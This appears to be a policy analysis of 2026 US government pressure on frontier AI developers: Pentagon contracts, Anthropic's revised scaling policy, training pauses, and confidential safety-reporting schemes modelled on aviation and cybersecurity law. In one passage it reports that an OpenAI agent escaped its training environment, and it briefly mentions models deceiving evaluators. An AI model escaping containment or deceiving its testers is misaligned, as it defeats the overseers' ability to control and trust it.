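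Google signed an amended contract with the Pentagon on 27 April, according to a person cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the contract lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Google accepted that it had no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.

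Google maintains that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Critics replied that the contract does not make these limits binding. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that his employer "can't veto usage", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google also reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, while OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its own. There can be good reasons for this, since a filter designed for the public may block a bomb disposal officer's questions about explosives. But such an agreement means that Google's technical safeguards depend partly on the government, whose use of AI they are supposed to limit.

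| Developer | Permitted uses | Limits in the contract | Technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Most national security work | Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare | No means of blocking a banned use |
| xAI | All lawful use | None known | Not public |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | A ban on deliberate domestic surveillance; on weapons, mainly existing rules | Data centres only; OpenAI controls the classifiers |
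| Google | Any lawful government purpose | A stated position on surveillance and weapons that critics consider unenforceable | Reportedly adjustable at the government's request |

Bargaining power may explain these differences better than pressure alone. OpenAI signed at the height of the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic, yet it got tighter terms than Google, which signed two months later. By then Judge Lin had blocked much of that campaign, although the D.C. Circuit had left one designation in force. In February the Pentagon was about to lose its main classified supplier and needed OpenAI quickly, but by late April it had two other suppliers.

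In 2018 an employee revolt pushed Google out of Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. This time close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, but the leadership did not give way, as Fortune (2026) reported. In February, however, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. The Pentagon evidently found it easier to accept a company turning down a project than one restricting how the military could use a product it had bought.

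OpenAI and Google had also loosened some of their policies before Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms in January 2026. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that dates from September 2023. Under the original version, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards ready or pause training and deployment.

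Version 3.0 removed the pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place but had weakened its promises about future ones. For example, Anthropic moved protection against state hackers who try to steal a model's weights from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could relax if rivals did not match them, but it now starts from looser ones that it will tighten if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

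Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but nonbinding goals. Outsiders therefore get more information, but the company has promised to do less, and it still writes and mostly grades the reports itself. It removed nuclear and radiological risks from the policy, along with references to cyber operations, without explanation. Six weeks later it kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of the model's cyber abilities.

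Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before they finished.
- **The political climate.** Governments had acted slowly on safety and had come to care more about competitiveness.
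- **Cost.** One company might not be able to meet the highest requirements alone. RAND, a research institute, had called the strictest security standard "currently not possible".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, suggested to Time that the company had made the change more for safety than because of competition. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, by Duffy and Eadicicco, quotes him as arguing that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund write that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so could trigger a ruinous pause. They were unhappy about losing the pause at first but came to think that honesty about it was better than a promise the company would not keep. The old promise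 was also weaker than many people believed, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent ones. OpenAI had reserved a similar right in its own safety framework in April 2025.

Because the dates coincided, many people suspected that Anthropic had given in to Hegseth. A source told CNN that the change was "separate and unrelated", and Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had given the Wall Street Journal a similar denial. Denials from a company's side are weak evidence. There is stronger evidence in the timeline: the employee who led the rewrite says he had been pushing for it for about a year, and Anthropic published a roadmap and a first Risk Report alongside the rewrite, which it could hardly have written in a day.

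The change also gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop its bans on surveillance and autonomous warfare, and Anthropic kept both. Months of difficult negotiation may have affected the timing, but nobody has produced evidence of that. The government probably influenced the decision more by failing to pass a law requiring every developer to pause in the same circumstances. Such a law would have removed Anthropic's main argument for dropping the promise.

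Anthropic kept changing its safety policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 came back online, so anyone who wants to hold the company to its policy has to check which version applied at the time.

### The announcements of 30 November

Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei disclosed the delay in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", an essay published on 30 November. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is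 Paused For Six Weeks*).

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has embedded outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Embedded evaluators could matter a great deal for candour, because they can hear an engineer's doubts without waiting for someone to report them.

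Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a real setback for Anthropic, but the company chose its length and will decide when it ends. Under the old policy, an outsider could at least have argued that Anthropic was obliged to pause.

He also asked for legislation that would bind his company and its rivals. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and some way to pace frontier development. He wanted states to be free to go further in most areas and opposed weakening companies' liability for harm they cause through carelessness, according to long quotations in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company that wanted only good publicity would have had little reason to ask to remain exposed to lawsuits.

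The same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N places in a text, then

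perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, which falls to 4 if the probability is one in four. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it doesn't directly measure whether a model can break into a bank or deceive its testers. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so somebody would have to work out how perplexity relates to people's ability to monitor them.

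Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not propose where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. For now, their plan is a proposal for a commitment. OpenAI's earlier pause is more concrete. The company wrote that it had stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, had already reported a pause after an escape on 18 August, so either there were two pauses or one of the dates is imprecise. In both accounts, OpenAI paused because of a failure inside the company, not because an agency demanded it.

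Companies also compete for staff by making safety commitments. Amodei wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates just say what they think Anthropic wants to hear. Still, competition for staff gives a developer a reason to improve its safety policy that is independent of federal policy.

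### Agencies that investigate or sue

Some officials can require developers to provide information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored for harm to children and teenagers from companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or confidant. The companies included Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI, xAI and Meta, but not Anthropic. Because the FTC was using its power to conduct studies, it did not accuse any company of breaking the law, but it can open enforcement cases later.

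The next month OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This was unusually frank for a company under inquiry, and it suggests that the FTC's orders had not deterred OpenAI from publishing such data. The orders may not have prompted the disclosure either, because the parents of a teenager who died by suicide had already sued the company in August.

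State officials have had a clearer effect. In October 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its corporate restructuring. In the agreements that secured this, OpenAI accepted that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt the release of a model.

In January 2026 Hegseth announced that Grok would run on Pentagon networks. Two days later California's attorney general opened an investigation into sexualised images of real people that users were making with Grok. Musk's companies restricted the feature that same week. Regulators abroad were also threatening action, so the restriction can't be credited to California alone. It changed what the product did but provided no new information about how xAI tests it.

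The Justice Department won antitrust rulings against Google over search in 2024 and advertising technology in 2025. Those cases did not stop the Pentagon from buying Gemini, and there is no visible sign that they changed what Google discloses about the safety of its models.

### Four companies and too many causes

| Developer | Government pressure | Change in commitment or sharing |
|---|---|---|
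| OpenAI | Pentagon demand for lawful-use terms; conditions from two attorneys general | Accepted the terms, then tightened the surveillance clause; gave a safety committee power to halt releases |
| Google | Pentagon demand for lawful-use terms; antitrust suits | Accepted broad terms; signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May |
| xAI | Pentagon demand for lawful-use terms; California investigation | Accepted the terms; restricted image editing; signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May |
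| Anthropic | Ultimatum and designation; export order | Dropped its promise to pause but kept its two bans; promised more access and notice in June; delayed training in November |

Google and xAI gave up control over how the military uses their models and then, within weeks or months, gave civilian testers more access to the models. A single "cooperation" score would hide this, because a developer's limits on customers and its openness with testers can change in opposite directions.

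Four companies are also too few to establish what caused these changes. If pressure had no effect and each company were independently as likely to tighten its commitments as to loosen them, all four would still move in the same direction one time in eight. The actual odds are higher because these companies copy each other's policies, hire each other's staff and bid for the same contracts. There is also no comparable American developer that the government left alone.

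In the same months, models also became much better at hacking, OpenAI had its own safety failure, and Anthropic went public less than two weeks before Amodei's essay. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions on AI were growing and that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. A developer that expected a stricter Congress might well announce its own limits first, and outsiders could easily mistake its motive for conscience or fear of the Pentagon. Dated internal drafts would help separate these explanations, as they might for Anthropic's February policy, but the companies have published very few.

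## Reporting systems that keep safety information away from enforcers

Most of the divisions between agencies in these disputes arose by accident or from a quarrel. In aviation, the government deliberately separated safety reporting from enforcement so that pilots would tell one agency about mistakes they were hiding from another. Later laws on cybersecurity and AI took different approaches, which give less complete protection to whoever reports a problem.

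### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Flying's *ASRS* cites this gap as the reason for creating such a system.

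The FAA started a reporting programme in April 1975 and promised not to punish people who reported their own mistakes, but most kept quiet. Aero Crew News' *NASA's ASRS* explains that they saw reporting as "confessing a crime to the police", because the FAA also enforced the rules and could fine them or suspend their licences. Pilots had to trust one FAA office not to pass their reports to another.

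The FAA soon recognised the problem and asked NASA to take over, according to *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, a NASA paper. NASA studied aviation but could not punish anyone, and it wanted the reports for its research on human error. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. Officials had argued over how much immunity to offer, and AOPA, a pilots' association, reports that James Dow, the FAA's acting head in 1975, insisted on strong immunity.

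The system works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant who makes or sees a mistake sends NASA a report. Anyone who wants immunity has to file within 10 days.
2. NASA's analysts check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. The system does not protect those reports, and NASA passes them, with names, to the Justice Department or the accident investigators.
3. For every other report, analysts may phone the reporter with questions. They then send back the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and delete other details that could identify anyone.
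4. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards and adds the anonymous report to a public database.
5. If the FAA discovers the mistake by itself and opens a case, the pilot can produce the stamped strip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension.

The waiver does not cover deliberate violations or those that show a pilot is unqualified, and it is not available to anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. Under a stricter rule on names, the FAA may not ask NASA who filed a report, and NASA may not tell the FAA.

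The system reduces both p and L in the disclosure inequality, where p is the chance that a report reaches someone who can punish the reporter and L is the loss if that person acts. The FAA had promised to reduce only L in its 1975 programme.

### What a million and a half reports can show

The number of reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System is strong evidence that people trust it enough to use it. Reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000 by 1997, most of them from pilots (*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, 1997). In its first 30 years the system received more than 474,000 reports and issued over 2,500 safety alerts, or about one for every 190 reports (AVweb, *Aviation Safety Reporting System Turns 30*). The total number of reports has since passed 1.5 million (Aero Crew News, *Searching for Safety in the Airline Industry*).

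The evidence that NASA's reporting system made flying safer is weaker. An alert about a confusing chart can prevent a crash, and airline accidents did become much rarer after 1976. But aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, and after the same 1974 crash the FAA required airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. We cannot observe how safe flying would have been in those decades without NASA's system.

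The reports are also a biased sample, so they can show that a hazard exists but not how often it occurs. Suppose pilots stray from their assigned altitude 1,000 times and misread a checklist 1,000 times. Controllers can see the altitude errors on radar, so perhaps 30% of those pilots file a report to protect themselves, while only 5% report the checklist errors. NASA then gets 300 reports of altitude errors and 50 of checklist errors, although both are equally common. Similarly, an increase in reports may reflect more danger, more trust in the reporting system or stricter enforcement.

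NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System would be hard to copy for AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but there are only a few frontier AI developers, and a detailed report of a flaw in a model's safeguards would usually identify the company that built it. AI developers therefore need limits on what officials may do with a report more than they need anonymity.

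### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress set limits of this kind in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which people often call CISA 2015 and can easily confuse with the agency CISA. The act protects "cyber threat indicators", such as a method of getting past a security control, and "defensive measures" against attacks, but it does not require anyone to share them.

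Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, which contains the act, companies send indicators to a portal at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The portal automatically passes them to other departments, including Commerce, Justice and the Pentagon. The president may set up a second portal elsewhere, but not at the Pentagon or the NSA, even though the Pentagon receives copies of the indicators. CISA, which runs the portal, needs a company's consent before it tells other agencies who sent an indicator.

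The main protections apply to what happens next:

- Courts must dismiss lawsuits against a company over the sharing itself, if it followed the act's procedures.
- The public cannot obtain the indicators through freedom of information requests, and the company keeps its trade secret rights.
- Agencies may use the indicators only for listed purposes, which include cybersecurity, preventing serious harm, and prosecuting crimes such as hacking and espionage.
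- No federal or state agency may use them to regulate a company's lawful activities, or in an enforcement action over those activities. Agencies may draw on them when writing cybersecurity rules.
- Competitors may exchange them without breaking antitrust law.

The government also may not make a contract depend on a company's sharing indicators, according to the U.S. Code.

These protections might not have helped Anthropic much in 2026. A jailbreak arguably counts as an indicator, since it is a way past a security control. But Commerce could argue that restricting a model with weak safeguards serves a cybersecurity purpose, which the act allows. The Pentagon could argue that a supply-chain designation is a purchasing decision rather than regulation. A developer could contest both arguments but couldn't be sure of winning. The act doesn't seem to cover other information that AI testers want,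 such as a model's knowledge of biological weapons or an engineer's suspicion that the model is deceiving its evaluators.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act does not specifically address AI. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information. He told Roll Call that the act's definitions could arguably cover much of what is needed for AI (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He still wanted Congress to add distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers.

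### How much companies shared

Inspectors general from seven parts of the government found that sharing of cyber threat information improved in 2019 and 2020 (Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Unclassified Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2021)). The DHS inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), which examines the automated portal, shows that sharing then declined.

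| Year | Participants outside the federal government | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The indicator totals are very weak evidence about companies in general. They collapsed in 2022 mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing, and recovered in 2024 mainly because one cybersecurity platform joined. That platform supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants.

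The number of participants, a more informative measure, fell by about two thirds in four years while the act's protections were fully in force, so legal protection alone did not keep companies involved. The inspector general blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit participants. Only 10 of the 135 participants the inspector general approached answered its questions, and those 10 found the portal useful.

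The portal's figures leave out what companies share by email, in meetings and through industry groups. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the act has "demonstrably strengthened" American cyber defences. The act may have done so through these other routes, but the portal's figures don't demonstrate it.

### A law that keeps expiring

The act lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). CISA kept the portal running, but a former CISA official told MeriTalk that companies with new information would have to ask their lawyers about the risk of public records requests and attention from law enforcement.

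The February renewal applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). This helped companies that had risked sharing information during the lapse, but a lawyer giving advice in October 2025 could not have counted on it.

A stopgap funding bill in September extended the act to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*), so in early December it was still in force but had only days left. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has refused to allow a long renewal unless Congress also bars officials from pressing social media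 companies to restrict speech. The Trump administration wants a simple extension, so the delay is not due to disagreement between agencies.

Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the long-term authority ended, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. Companies with established contacts apparently still share information, but the effect is probably greater on companies without them and on the sharing of new kinds of information. Bureaucracy Times reports that experts consulted for GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) considered uncertainty about liability a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools.

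In March 2025 DHS also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which it had set up in 2006. Federal law generally requires groups that advise the government to meet in public and keep public records. The council was exempt, so banks, power companies and officials could discuss their weaknesses together in private. It offered no immunity, but it gave people somewhere to mention a worry before they could prove it, whereas the 2015 act mainly protects technical facts that somebody has already identified. Companies can still talk to officials one at a time, and there seems to be no good measurement of how much the closure reduced candour.

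### California's compulsory reports

California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and puts few limits on what officials do with the reports. Developers must give the date, explain in plain words what happened and why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and state whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents. Urgent reports, which are due within 24 hours, go to whichever authority is appropriate, which may be the police.

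The emergency office and the attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature and other state agencies, as well as to the federal government. The reports stay out of public records, but from 2027 the emergency office must publish an anonymized annual summary of them. Because there are so few developers, readers may be able to guess which one had an incident.

The law has no equivalent of the 2015 act's ban on regulatory use. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, and the law does not bar using the developer's own report as evidence. A developer that reports a loss of control over a model may reveal that it broke its published safety policy.

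California instead makes it riskier for developers to stay silent. Failing to report is itself a violation, and the law protects employees who disclose serious risks, which makes exposure more likely. In the disclosure inequality, this raises s, r and M but does not change p. The approach should work fairly well for an incident that many employees witnessed, but it does much less for an engineer's private doubt, which nobody has to report.

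### What the federal order's confidentiality clause covers

Executive Order 14409 does not define its "appropriate" confidentiality and use requirements for early access. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that strong safeguards will be critical because the government will hold unreleased models. How much the clause protects a developer depends on which risks the developer is worried about.

| Possible event | Protection in the order's text |
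|---|---|
| An official leaks the model's details to a competitor | Fairly strong. The clause covers confidentiality and intellectual property, and existing law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority |
| A foreign spy or a disloyal employee steals the model | The clause calls for cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements but does not specify them |
| The NSA passes a test result to Commerce's export bureau | Unclear. Developers give access to "the Federal Government", so passing a result between agencies may not count as disclosure |
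| Commerce or the Pentagon uses the result against the developer | Only if somebody has written a use restriction into the framework or an agreement |
| A developer reports a jailbreak after release | None. The clause covers access before release |

The text in the Federal Register also contains no confidentiality terms for the Treasury's vulnerability clearinghouse. The unpublished framework may fill some of these gaps. But companies decide what to disclose partly by considering the worst case, and a developer cannot enforce the order in court.

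Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the NSA, which decides whether a model is covered, is an intelligence agency and not a civilian regulator. It is a little like NASA in that it cannot fine a developer. But NASA was separate from the FAA, while the NSA is part of the Pentagon, and it reportedly pushed for export controls on Anthropic's models before the June order, so developers have much less reason to see it as neutral.

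### Two proposals for reform

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch errors. It proposes that the Pentagon designate independent research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres do research for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. They already have secure buildings and technical staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The paper also proposes that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive covered models early.

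A second assessor could catch mistakes, especially if it used different tests. As it stands, the proposal would do less to encourage developers to be candid. The centres would be independent of the developers but not of the Pentagon, which would choose them. Anthropic would feel little safer sharing information with a laboratory if it had to forward everything to the department that had blacklisted the company.

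Pilots trust NASA's reporting system even though the FAA pays for it, because the FAA is not allowed to learn their names. A research centre would need a similar rule that lets it tell the government what a model can do while withholding the developer's frank notes, or that at least bars their use as evidence. The rule would also need an exception for immediate danger, with a clear definition of the term.

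Frazier proposes changing the law to strengthen ONCD, the White House cyber office, using the US Trade Representative as a model. Congress created a special trade negotiator in 1962 because it thought the State Department let foreign policy influence trade decisions too much, and later gave the office "primary responsibility" for trade policy. Frazier would give the cyber director the same responsibility for cyber strategy, the lead in responding to new cyber risks, and power to check that agencies' rules do not conflict. He would also give the office more authority over the rest of the executive branch, including oversight of other agencies' cyber spending.

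These powers would probably help with ordinary confusion. A director with clear authority could have decided which agency tests a model first, and whether a developer that has satisfied CAISSI must repeat the work for the NSA. The powers would have done little about the two biggest shocks of 2026, the June export order and the designation of Anthropic. Commerce issued the order at the president's direction, after calls that included the cyber director, and a separate statute gave the defense secretary power to make the designation. A title also doesn't guarantee control, even for the trade office. In 2025 the treasury and commerce secretaries led important trade negotiations because the president wanted them to.

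Frazier accepts that the reforms would not guarantee better policy. They could also make companies more guarded, because a stronger coordinator would presumably see more of what each agency knows and pass it on more efficiently. Congress could avoid this by combining the new authority with limits on how every agency, including the coordinator's own office, may use the information.

### When a shield protects misconduct

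Any rule that protects people who report problems can also protect people who deserve punishment. A developer might know for months that its model was helping criminals, then file a confidential report the day before a newspaper published the story. If the report gave it immunity, the system would have rewarded the delay. Even when nobody abuses the secrecy, customers and victims may never learn that the company knew about the problem.

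Aviation limits abuse by excluding crimes, accidents and deliberate violations from protection, and by letting the FAA act on evidence it finds elsewhere. Those limits would be harder to apply to a company. Investigators can usually tell whether one pilot meant to break a rule, but hundreds of employees may have contributed to a model's release, only some of whom knew about the flaw.

The case for leniency is also weaker for companies. A careless pilot is likely to die in the crash, so pilots have a strong reason to be careful whether or not the FAA punishes them. A developer can profit from an early release while other people suffer most of the harm. Fear of lawsuits and penalties helps make companies careful, which is presumably why Amodei, in his November essay, opposed weakening developers' liability.

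A narrower protection would bar an agency from using a developer's disclosure against it, but would still let the agency punish any violation it proved from other evidence. The protection could also end if the developer failed to fix the problem by a set date. It is hard to prove that the other evidence was obtained without the report's help. An export official who has read a confidential report knows exactly what to look for, and could test for the flaw the following week and present the result as independent evidence. A restriction on use is therefore much more convincing if the official never sees the report.
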